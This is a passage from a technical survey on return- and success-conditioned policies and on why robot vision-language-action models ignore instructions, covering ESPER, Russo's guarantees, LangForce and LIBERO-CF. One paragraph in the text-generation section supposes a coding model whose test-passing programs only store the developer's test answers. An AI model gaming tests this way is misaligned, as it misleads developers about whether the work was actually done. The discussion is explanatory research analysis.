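The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's best average is 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, so ESPER's lead may be much larger than the table suggests.

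ESPER also followed requests more closely. In the game 2048, changing the target moved its win rate anywhere between 30% and 80%. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of the 5 million recorded steps brought ESPER closer to its targets but made no difference to the Decision Transformer, as one would expect if the labels are the problem.

ESPER needs a good model of how the environment reacts, and its opposing objectives make training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A dataset also allows many clusterings, some of which lead to worse policies. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, add that ESPER removes information about random changes of state but not about random rewards, and that it gives the same label to different behaviours with the same average return. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right have the same average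 return, a request for that return produces a mixture of both.

### Removing chance from the condition

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned vector z that summarises the rest of the episode, and they restrict what z may contain. Given the history h, the current state s and the action a, it must carry no information about the reward r or the next state s′:

I(z; r | h, s, a) = 0 and I(z; s′ | h, s, a) = 0.

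In the example, once the policy has gambled, the label 10 or 0 carries 0.47 bits of information about the result, which is all the remaining uncertainty. A vector that records only the choice to gamble gives no further information about the result. A controllable policy needs high mutual information between the condition and its actions, and this constraint keeps the condition from also containing information about luck.

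Earlier methods limited the total information about the future in z. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces a bad compromise, because the limit applies equally to information about the policy's own actions and information about chance. A strict limit removes the variety of behaviour that makes conditioning useful, while a loose limit lets z keep information about chance.

A user cannot read z directly, so the system learns to predict the average return for each vector. At run time it samples many vectors and uses the one with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the predicted average equals the average the policy achieves, a property they call consistency, if the constraint holds exactly, the data match the environment, and the networks fit perfectly. In principle, a user could instead pick the vector whose predicted return is closest to a modest request, but the paper's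 procedure always uses the highest prediction.

The first experiment used the bandit with returns of 0 and 1, where no target return works. Training used 1,000 pulls, and the better arm's success rate varied from 90% down to 50%. At every success rate, return conditioning chose the two arms about equally often, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

The second experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways. With 100 recorded episodes and 30% random actions in the data, the Decision Transformer and the new method performed similarly. With 70% random actions, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, but the new method still learned reasonable behaviour. On simulated robots with added noise, the new method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder robots such as Humanoid.

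Neither repair lets users request more than the environment can deliver on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching. The later *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) also relabels recorded trajectories, so that a Decision Transformer stays reliable in games with both an opponent and random events.

### What success conditioning guarantees

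Russo reaches a more favourable conclusion about conditioning on a binary success event. Let π₀ be the policy that generated the data. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of success after action a in state s if π₀ makes all later choices, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions that π₀ takes there. Exact success conditioning produces the policy

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The size of the effect depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

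influence(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))²,

where π₀ supplies the probabilities of the actions. Influence is zero if π₀ always takes the same action, or if every action it takes succeeds equally often.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative improvement in the probability of success from using π₊ for one step and π₀ afterwards
- the size of the policy change, measured by the χ² divergence, Σ (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀
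- the action-influence

The update changes each action's probability by a fraction (Q − V)/V. Averaging the square of this fraction over the old policy's actions gives the χ² divergence, which is also how influence is defined. Averaging Q − V over the new policy's actions and dividing by V gives the relative one-step improvement, which equals the same number. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the one-step improvement cannot be either. Using π₊ at every step improves success by at least as much, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

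Russo's two-armed bandit, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, shows how small the improvement can be. Both rates differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.005, so the influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. The success rate rises by that proportion, from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the update achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

By the same mathematics, success conditioning is a trust-region method, which maximizes the estimated gain while limiting how far the policy moves. Russo shows that π₊ is the exact solution when the χ² divergence measures the distance and the average action-influence sets the limit. The divergence and the action-influence are both averaged over states, weighted by how often successful episodes visit each state. The data determine the limit, so nobody has to choose it.

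The χ² divergence is especially strict about rare actions. If π₀ takes an action once in 10,000 times and the limit is 1, the action's probability can rise only to about 1%. The same limit on a common form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence would allow about 16%. But a trust region can still allow a large step. In the gambling example, the influence for the event "return is 10" is 1, which is enough for the policy to abandon the safe action completely.

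Since policy change equals one-step improvement, developers can estimate the improvement before they deploy the new policy. They compare the action probabilities of the old and new policies in states from successful episodes they already have. A tiny difference indicates that the update has achieved little. Russo derives this for exact conditioning and leaves open how well it works in large-scale training.

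Repeating the update can overcome a slow start. Russo left open whether it converges, and Brun proves that, for a broad class of problems, it converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the initial policy already takes. In the two-armed bandit, each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so it takes 148 rounds to reach a probability of 95%. In the bandit where the good action succeeds nine times as often but makes up only 10% of the data, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1, and then to 81:1 after three rounds. Repetition thus quickly solves a problem that no choice of target could solve. However, each round uses the latest policy's success rates, and measuring them normally requires new episodes, which offline learning does not allow.

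### Choosing the success event

Russo's guarantee covers the probability of the chosen event, not the average return, so it is compatible with the failure in the gambling example. If the event is "return is 10", conditioning raises its probability from 5% to 10%, exactly the doubling expected with an influence of 1. The table shows the effect of four success events on the same data.

| Success event | Probability of the event, before and after | Share of safe actions after | Average return after |
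|---|---|---|---|
| Return is 10 | 5% → 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Return is at least 5 | 55% → 92% | 91% | 4.64 |
| Return is 5 | 50% → 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| Random label, probability = return/10 | 30% → 43% | 83% | 4.33 |

All four events become more likely, but in the first case the average return falls below its original 3. The last row uses a construction by Russo that extends the guarantee to average returns. The program rescales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A safe episode gets the label half the time, a winning gamble always gets it, and a losing gamble never does. The probability of success is now proportional to the average return, so raising one raises the other.

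Compared with these faithful labels, a return threshold is a proxy goal. Russo gives an exact formula for its effect in a single state:

gain with proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(proxy influence / faithful influence) × correlation.

Both gains are in true average return over one step, and the correlation measures whether actions that score well on the proxy also score well on the true objective. For "return is 10", the influences are 1 and 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.5. The correlation is −1 because the gamble scores higher on the proxy but has a lower average return. The formula therefore gives −1.5, which matches the actual result, since the faithful labels gain 1.33 and the proxy loses 2. For "return is at least 5", the correlation is +1 and the factor is 1.23, so this proxy does better than the faithful labels.

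A larger example has 100 slot-machine arms. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1, while the other averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. At a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical ordinary arm 30%, so conditioning strongly favours the good arm. At 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical ordinary arm 6.4%, so conditioning favours the ordinary arms. Developers who raise a threshold to get better behaviour can therefore see gains at first and then lose them.

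A Decision Transformer conditions on a particular return instead of a threshold, but the same distinction applies. The request defines an event, and making that event more likely does not necessarily improve the user's average result.

### Data collected under several requests

The guarantee also depends on what the new policy is compared with. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a policy that already responds to several requests trains on its own relabelled episodes, the training has the effect of two steps. It first averages the policy's behaviour over all requests, then shifts that average towards actions that succeed at each request. The second step improves on the average, but the result can still be worse than the original policy.

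Suppose action a produces outcome A 60% of the time and outcome B otherwise, and action b does the reverse. A policy that takes the better action for each request 90% of the time fulfils 58% of requests. If users request A and B equally often, the pooled data contain each action half of the time. Among episodes that ended in A, 60% used action a, so a policy retrained to imitate the actions that preceded each outcome takes a only 60% of the time when the user requests A. The retrained policy fulfils 52% of requests, and its choice of action depends less on the request than before.

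This does not contradict Russo either. The policy that generated the pooled data chose each action half of the time and would have fulfilled 50% of requests, so 52% is an improvement. If the program had used only the episodes recorded under a request for A, the share of action a would have risen from 90% to 93%.

Eysenbach and colleagues construct an example in which retraining lowers the reward by about 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds of retraining can make a policy steadily worse, whereas Brun's convergence result concerns a single objective. Retraining is most likely to do harm when different requests lead through the same states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a modified method that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

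### Text generation

A language model that writes a single reply avoids much of the luck problem. As Russo describes it, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment only appends that token. The same prompt and tokens therefore always give the same text. If success depends only on the text, exact success conditioning reproduces the distribution of successful texts and so succeeds every time. A model that solves a problem in 3% of its attempts would then solve it in 100% of them, whereas the gamble could only go from 5% to 10%.

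Real training only approximates exact conditioning. Russo shows that their success rates differ by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the extra prediction loss, summed over the episode, and M compares how often the successful recordings and the new policy visit the same states. When every transition is deterministic, M is 1, so with an extra loss of 0.02 the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

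Chance matters again if the success label is itself random. Suppose every reader rates one reply 7 out of 10, while a second reply gets 10 from a fifth of readers and 2 from the rest. If the developer defines success as a rating of 10, training selects the second reply every time, even though its average rating is only 3.6. Chance also matters in longer interactions, because the model doesn't control users' replies or the results of outside tools.

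Conditioning on success can produce unwanted output if the success criterion is wrong, even when the text fully determines the outcome. Suppose a coding model solves a task properly in 2% of its attempts, and in another 1% writes a program that only stores the answers to the developer's tests. Only these two kinds of program pass. With exact conditioning on passing, 67% of the output is proper solutions and 33% is stored answers. The measured success rate is then 100%, although a third of the programs do not do what the developer wanted.

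## How a model learns to ignore its condition

The policy in the gambling example acted on the user's request, but the results were poor. Other policies barely change their behaviour when the request changes. Researchers have found two causes. The training data may pair each scene with only one instruction, so the instruction adds no information beyond the camera image. The network may also pass on too little of the request, even when the data make it useful.

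### How much an instruction can teach

In a given scene o, the mutual information between the instruction c and the action a cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction:

I(c; a | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | a, o) ≤ H(c | o).

The inequality holds because the subtracted term is an entropy, which cannot be negative. The limit is 1 bit for a scene with two equally common tasks and 0 bits for a scene with only one task. For two tasks with a 95/5 split, the limit is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.

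Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(a | o) − H(a | o, c). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to calculate how much higher a policy's training loss is when it ignores the instruction. The lowest average loss is H(a | o, c) for a policy that uses the instruction and H(a | o) for one that uses only images. The difference is at most H(c | o). If one scene in twenty has two equally common tasks and the rest have one task each, using the instruction can lower the average loss by at most 0.05 bits.

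The instruction helps even less within an episode, because a recording has many frames but one instruction. Once the arm is holding the bowl above the stove, the image shows which task is under way. If two tasks look alike for the first 40 of 200 frames, the instruction can improve only a fifth of the predictions.

The bound describes the training data, not the finished policy. Suppose every recording from one kitchen has the instruction to put the bowl in the drawer. These recordings are equally consistent with a policy that follows any instruction, one that always uses the drawer, and one that stops moving when the instruction is unfamiliar. If a user asks the robot to put the bowl on the stove instead, its behavior depends on factors such as the other scenes in the data, what the language model learned before robot training, and which solution the training procedure finds.

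Xu and colleagues expect training to produce the vision-only policy because it is simpler. *CAST* (2025) likewise states that a model will ignore labels it does not need to predict the action. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the inequality. A bound near zero means only that fitting these recordings does not require a model to learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. Lian and colleagues overstate this when they write that such a bound prevents a model from learning that dependence.

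### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a model on three datasets with the instructions removed to find out how well a robot can perform from images alone. The model combines Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a network that generates movements. The table compares its success rates with those of the same design trained with instructions.

| Test | With instruction | Without instruction |
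|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 50 trials per task are few enough that chance alone could produce a gap of 3.2 points. The average also hides differences between tasks. Removing the instruction lowered success from 58.5% to 42.0% on the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, while success rose slightly on the six that end with closing a door or drawer.

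LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. In three of them, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions did nearly as well as the model with them. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share the same scene, so the instruction can provide up to 3.3 bits of information that the image lacks. The model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time on this suite, about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

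The third model learned from BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings. Its training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, because the visual cues that had replaced the instruction during training no longer worked.

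These experiments show that a model can fit much of the data without instructions, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. The normal model's 55.2% in SimplerEnv suggests that it used them to some extent. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests directly whether a trained policy follows instructions by giving it a different feasible instruction in a familiar scene.

### LangForce's two branches

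Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, rewards actions that reveal the instruction. Bayes' rule gives two forms of the same quantity, the log-likelihood ratio:

log [p(a | o, c) / p(a | o)] = log p(c | a, o) − log p(c | o).

In the scene with a 95/5 split, when the robot goes to the stove as instructed, the probability of the stove instruction rises from 0.05 to 1, a gain of log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. Going to the drawer as instructed gives a gain of only 0.07 bits. The average, weighted by how often each instruction occurs, is 0.29 bits, the same as the limit above. The ratio gives rare instructions more weight, but it cannot add information that the recordings lack.

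The method needs one prediction based on the image alone and another based on the image and the instruction. It gets both from the same network by changing the order of the input. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, and pass only the network's outputs at these tokens to the part that generates movements. Each token can draw only on tokens that come before it. Training runs two branches:

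1. In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries have access to the image but not to the instruction.
2. In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries have access to both.

Both branches learn to turn random noise into the recorded movement. Errors in the vision-only branch's movements update only the movement generator, so they do not train the shared vision-language model to rely on visual shortcuts. The total loss weights the full branch by 0.7 and the vision-only branch by 0.3, then subtracts 0.1 times an estimate of the log-likelihood ratio. The robot uses only the full branch at run time, so the method adds no computation at that stage.

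The program estimates the ratio in the derivation by measuring how well the network predicts the instruction from the image and the queries in the vision-only branch, then subtracting how well it predicts the instruction from the image alone. It holds the second term fixed, because training could otherwise increase the difference by making that prediction worse. However, the queries in this branch depend only on the image, so they cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image does not. The estimate therefore only loosely approximates the ratio, and the main evidence for the method is its results.

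In SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also tested partial versions:

| Version | Success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 55.2% |
| Normal model, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
| Queries and two branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Ratio term, no training on vision-only movements | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

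About half of the gain came without the ratio term. Success in SimplerEnv is also an indirect measure of how well a robot follows instructions, because each scene has only one task and a robot can succeed more often by handling objects better.

A test with a real robot arm is more direct. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so only the instruction identified the target. LangForce picked and placed the right vegetable in 81% of 120 trials, and the normal model did so in 59%. With a red block, whose colour was absent from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the normal model in 2.

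Lian and colleagues also report that, in the Goal suite, LangForce predicts the instruction from the image alone with less certainty than the normal model does. They take this as a sign that LangForce has kept a realistic uncertainty. But their figures amount to 13.7 bits per token for LangForce and 12.3 for the normal model, while identifying one of ten equally common instructions takes only 3.3 bits in total. Both models predict the instructions badly, and the higher figure may just mean that LangForce predicts them worse.

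In an independent test, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, compared LangForce with π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, LangForce succeeded 21% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% for π0.5. But when the objects had swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 21% for π0.5. The paper suggests that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it adapts less well to what the camera shows.

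The movement generator normally starts from random values and learns from data in which images predict actions better than instructions do. *APT* first trains it on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen, then adds the instructions and trains everything together. On a benchmark that shows four objects and asks for one at random, the extra stage raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with new ones. The instruction was informative in both cases, so the order of training can matter even when the data are suitable.

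### Why the target return has little effect

In Decision Transformers, Tanaka and colleagues found a cause in the network itself. A transformer combines information through attention. To update a token, it scores each token up to that point for relevance, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum. It uses the resulting weights to average the tokens' contents. The weights add up to one, so more weight for one token means less for the others.

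With 20 time steps, the input contains 20 returns-to-go, 20 states and 19 actions. If all the attention scores were equal, the returns would together get 34% of the weight. If each state scored 3 points higher than each return or action, it would get e³ (about 20) times as much weight as each of them, and the returns' combined share would fall to 4.5%.

Tanaka and colleagues measured attention weights on Ant's medium-replay data, where the robot had overshot every target. In the first attention layer, the current state token, from which the network predicts the next action, put most of its weight on states and little on returns.

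A small weight does not prove that the model ignores a token, because a token with 5% of the weight can still dominate the average if its contents are large. The weights also don't show why training produced them. One reason may be that twenty steps of a fast, steady gait already reveal which policy made the recording and roughly how much more reward it will earn. The return would then add little to predicting the next action, just as an instruction adds little in a scene with one task.

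### A separate path for the return

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, a redesign by Tanaka and colleagues, removes the returns from the shared sequence, so ordinary attention covers only states and actions. Two modules reintroduce the returns.

The Sequence Return Aligner gives each state or action token a second round of attention, restricted to the current and earlier returns. The weights again add up to one, but none of the weight can go to a state. The module adds the resulting summary z to the token x:

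x′ = x + (1 + λ) z.

Here λ contains one learned multiplier per feature, calculated from x and z. The multipliers start at zero, so the module begins with plain addition and learns how strongly each feature should respond to the returns.

The Stepwise Return Aligner uses only the return from the token's own time step. It rescales the token to a standard range and then computes

x″ = (1 + γ) x′ + β,

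where two small networks calculate γ and β from that return. If a feature has the value 0.5 and a low return gives γ = 0 and β = 0, the feature stays at 0.5. If a high return gives γ = 1 and β = 0.2, it becomes 1.2. This step follows each part of every layer, so the return can influence the calculation throughout.

The redesign's average error was about 45% lower on the simulated robots and 69% lower on Atari. The Atari figure depends heavily on Qbert, where the error fell from 184 to 41. Across the other three games, the reduction was about 49%.

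Grouping the robot results by dataset shows where the redesign helped most:

| Dataset | Decision Transformer error | Redesign error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay (many levels of skill) | 12.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Medium-expert (two levels) | 17.3 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Medium (one level) | 28.5 | 20.0 | 30% |

The redesign helped more when the recordings varied more in skill. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the very uneven distribution of returns. The separate path makes the return easy to use, but the network can still learn values of γ and β that barely change with the return. If the recordings do not link different returns to different actions, nothing in training prevents this.

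Tests of the separate parts also suggest that giving the return more attention is not enough, and that how the return changes the other features matters more. With plain addition and attention restricted to returns, the error on medium-replay data fell by 26% on Ant but only 1% on Hopper. The learned multipliers increased these reductions to 58% and 7%. The Stepwise Return Aligner, which has no attention weights, reduced the error by 81% and 41% by itself.

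Yang and Zhang's results separate the effect of the network from that of the training loss. In their tests, tracking error averaged 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for the redesign, and 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, which changes the training loss. Q-ALIGN DT also has a convolution layer that seems to help the return reach the action. A standard Decision Transformer trained with the same loss but without that layer had an error of about 12.8, so most of Q-ALIGN DT's improvement came from the loss and a smaller part from the network's design.

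### Attention and influence in robot models

If low attention also explained why robots disregard instructions, models that paid more attention to an instruction should follow it better. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested this on failed episodes from five models. They had a vision-language model write a correction for each failure, then reran the episode with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they used corrections inverted to give the opposite advice.

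Corrections received 0.41 to 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the model. No model did clearly better with real corrections than with inverted ones. LangForce had the highest ratio, yet it recovered 6.0% of its failures with a real correction, 1.2% with an inverted one, and 9.5% when it simply tried again with different random numbers. The difference between real and inverted corrections could be due to chance.

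Attention can also look correct while the robot does the wrong thing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects away from where they had been in π0.5's training scenes. The network's attention from the object's name followed the object to its new location, but the arm usually went to the old location. It reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The parts of the network that process the image receive the instruction and pass on the named object's location, and the parts that generate movements also receive the instruction directly. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image-processing parts, the robot never reached the moved object. When they blocked the direct route instead, it reached the moved object 64 times, and in the original scenes it reached the object in 199 of 200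 episodes.

The direct route had apparently learned to connect each object's name with a fixed place. The name, the place and the image always agreed during training, so nothing in the recordings discouraged this. Although the policy had learned the wrong connection, it was still responding to the instruction, and its behaviour could have had high mutual information with the instruction. Blocking a route measures its influence on behaviour, which attention weights alone cannot do.

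### What only new data can fix

A better loss or network can help when the recordings contain information that the policy fails to use. This was true of the scene with four vegetables and of the medium-replay datasets, which contain many levels of skill. Yu and colleagues take this approach by adding a mutual-information term to the training of a diffusion planner. If every scene has a single task, however, the recordings contain no information about the effect of a different instruction for these methods to use. The policy can follow that instruction only if it has learned how from other scenes or from earlier training.

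Lian and colleagues describe collecting data in ambiguous scenes as the long-term and fundamental solution, and their loss as a way to make better use of existing recordings. Even a few recordings of a second task help. If one of 100 recordings of a scene shows a different task, the limit rises from 0 to 0.08 bits. With five it rises to 0.29, with twenty to 0.72, and with fifty to the maximum of 1 bit.

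The new instructions must also come with different actions. If half of the recordings are labeled "put the bowl in the drawer" and the other half "place the bowl inside the drawer", the uncertainty about the wording is 1 bit, but the wording still provides no information about the action. *CAST* therefore proposes adding alternative instructions with matching actions to existing recordings.

Park and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions without changing the recorded movements. One instruction normally covers a whole episode, even though the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object in turn. They divided 43,771 episodes into segments and added about 273,000 sentences describing how the robot moves in each. They then trained the same five models with and without these sentences. For each robot, they compared its path after a correction with its path after the opposite correction.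 The paths differed in the requested direction in about 84% of episodes with the added sentences and about 53% without them, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The improvement did not extend to other kinds of requests. When Park and colleagues specified which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, the models trained with the added sentences complied in no more than about half of their successful episodes, about as often as a policy that ignored the request would. When the instruction described a path around an invisible barrier, the models did not follow it in any successful episode. Most of the added sentences gave directions of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach them from.

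## Robots that do the familiar task instead of the requested one

Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a tin of soup from a table that also has a milk carton on it. A user asks for the milk, and the robot picks up the soup. An ordinary benchmark does not catch this mistake because it tests each scene only with the instruction that the robot practised there, so a policy that follows the instruction gets the same score as one that only recognises the scene.

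Many robot models score about 97% on LIBERO, but in three of its four suites the starting scene almost determines the task. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated that knowing the starting scene leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task across the four suites, nearly all of it from the Goal suite. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a model pretrained on robot and vision-language data with one that skipped this stage. Both scored about 97% on LIBERO. On CALVIN, which tests robots in an environment absent from their training data, the pretrained model completed an average of 4.1 tasks in a row and the other 3.7.

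A counterfactual test keeps the familiar scene but gives a different instruction that the robot could carry out there. The evaluator records whether the gripper touches the named object (grounding) and whether the robot finishes the task (success). Grounding measures the robot's choice of object separately from the skill needed to handle it.

### LIBERO-CF

*When Vision Overrides Language* builds such a test, LIBERO-CF, from LIBERO's scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

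- CF-Spatial: 15 tasks with objects that were only background during training
- CF-Object: 10 tasks with a different target object from the practised one
- CF-Long: 10 tasks with several steps and new targets
- CF-OOD: 15 tasks with objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data

Each model had 50 trials per task. The table gives averages over the suites, and "old" refers to the task the robot had practised in the scene. An arm can touch both objects in one trial, so the two grounding rates may add up to more than 100%.

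| Model | Touched requested object | Touched old object | Finished requested task | Finished old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

When asked to do a new task, π0.5 finished the old one in 60.9% of trials. This suggests that its low success on the requested task is not simply due to a lack of skill, because a robot that tried to pick up the right object and dropped it would not have finished the old task.

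A further experiment removed the practised object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. Across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, average grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and average success from 20% to 40%. For π0.5 alone, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The models could therefore do many of these tasks but did not do them while the familiar object was present. Some of the gain may also come from the emptier scene having fewer obstacles.

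The same failure occurred on a real robot arm. π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one each for the left and right cups. The arm took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. In another scene, the robot had been trained to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the user asked for only the apple, it often added the banana too.

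### Deleting the instruction

A simpler test deletes the instruction and leaves everything else alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* did this with three models on the original LIBERO tasks:

| Model | With instruction | Instruction deleted | Instruction deleted, Goal suite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

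The model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions averaged 71% on the same four suites. Deleting the instruction at test time is a different experiment, because it tests a trained policy on an input absent from its training. OpenVLA-OFT's 69.1% is close to that 71%, so the instruction probably had little effect on its performance outside the Goal suite.

Testing a policy with an empty instruction can reveal a habit of doing the familiar task, but a low score does not rule one out. π0 fell to 18.5% on this test, yet on LIBERO-CF it finished the old task almost five times as often as the requested one. An empty instruction may lower a policy's score simply because the input is unfamiliar.

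### Words that trigger a memorised motion

The opposite fault is to respond to the instruction without checking where things are. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests for this with a red object and a blue one, placed one above the other. The instruction names either a position or a colour. The robots had seen both objects and both positions in training, but the test combined them with the instructions in new ways. The table shows how often each robot grasped the right object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

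| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A robot that did not understand colour words would score about 50%. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 model scored 5%, which means it responded to them consistently but wrongly. In training, the word "red" had accompanied a downward movement. In the test, the red object was at the top, but the arm still moved down.

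Being-H0.5 has the scene habit instead and tends to take the upper object, which was the correct choice for "top" and "red". π0.5 often stopped moving early. The paper suggests that the word and the image pushed the robot toward opposite movements that cancelled out, but this is a guess.

A memorised sequence can also override an instruction. In the same paper, robots trained on packing a burger and then either fries or a drink. When the instruction was to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5's success rate fell to 5%, from an average of 52.5% on the trained sequences. The robots tended to reach for the burger first, which came first in every training episode.

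### Three rules that fit the same recordings

The soup example shows how both faults arise. Suppose the robot has also practised in a second scene, where it picked up the milk from the right side of the table. At least three rules fit all of its recordings:

- Scene rule: go left in the first scene and right in the second.
- Instruction rule: go left for "soup" and right for "milk".
- Intended rule: find the named object and go there.

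Now the user asks for the milk in the first scene, where it stands at the back. The scene rule sends the arm left to the soup, and the instruction rule sends it right, where there may be nothing useful. Only the intended rule sends it to the back. Both faults arise because either the scene or the instruction alone is enough to identify the movement in the recordings, so training does not require the policy to combine them.

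In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six models by keeping five LIBERO scenes unchanged, asking for a different object in each, and recording where the gripper first closed.

| Model | Episodes | Closed at the scene's usual target | Closed at the named object's usual place | Closed on the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
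| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene rule, and the other three the instruction rule. Across all six, the gripper closed on the named object first in 2 of 1,000 episodes. These scenes were chosen to separate the two rules, which other scenes may not do. In LIBERO's Object suite, every training target is in one of only two places. An arm that goes to the named object's usual place may therefore happen to pick up the scene's familiar object, which would count as doing the old task in LIBERO-CF.

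In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. It repeated the scene's original task in 52% of trials, did another practised task in 15%, and followed the changed request, at least approximately, in 27%. It moved without any recognisable aim in only 4%.

The robot still uses some visual information when it retrieves a memorised movement. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and shifted them. Each time, the arm chose the object that had taken the named object's place, but adjusted its reach to that object's shifted position. The robot thus chose the wrong target based on the instruction, then used vision to guide its grasp.

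### New instructions for recorded scenes

One way to break the scene rule is to give the same scene several instructions with different actions. The method in *CAST* generates such examples from existing recordings:

1. A program divides each recording into simple movements, such as going forward or turning left. The points between them become decision points.
2. At each decision point, a vision-language model proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command that would begin to carry it out.
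3. A small policy, trained only to obey simple commands, turns the command into a short sequence of actions.
4. The program attaches these actions to the recording as an alternative ending.

The small policy is easier to control than a general one because its training labels come from the recorded movements and so always match them. Since the method generates no new images, the final policy learns how to begin an alternative task but not what the camera would show as that task continues.

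Eleven people judged a sample of the added instruction labels and found about 70% of them correct. Even so, in real navigation tests with 27 instructions, the policy trained with them succeeded about twice as often as one trained only on descriptions of what the robots had actually done. A robot arm showed a similar gain when other objects lay on the table. When the target was alone, the two policies performed about equally well, as one would expect if the added labels mainly helped the policy use the instruction.

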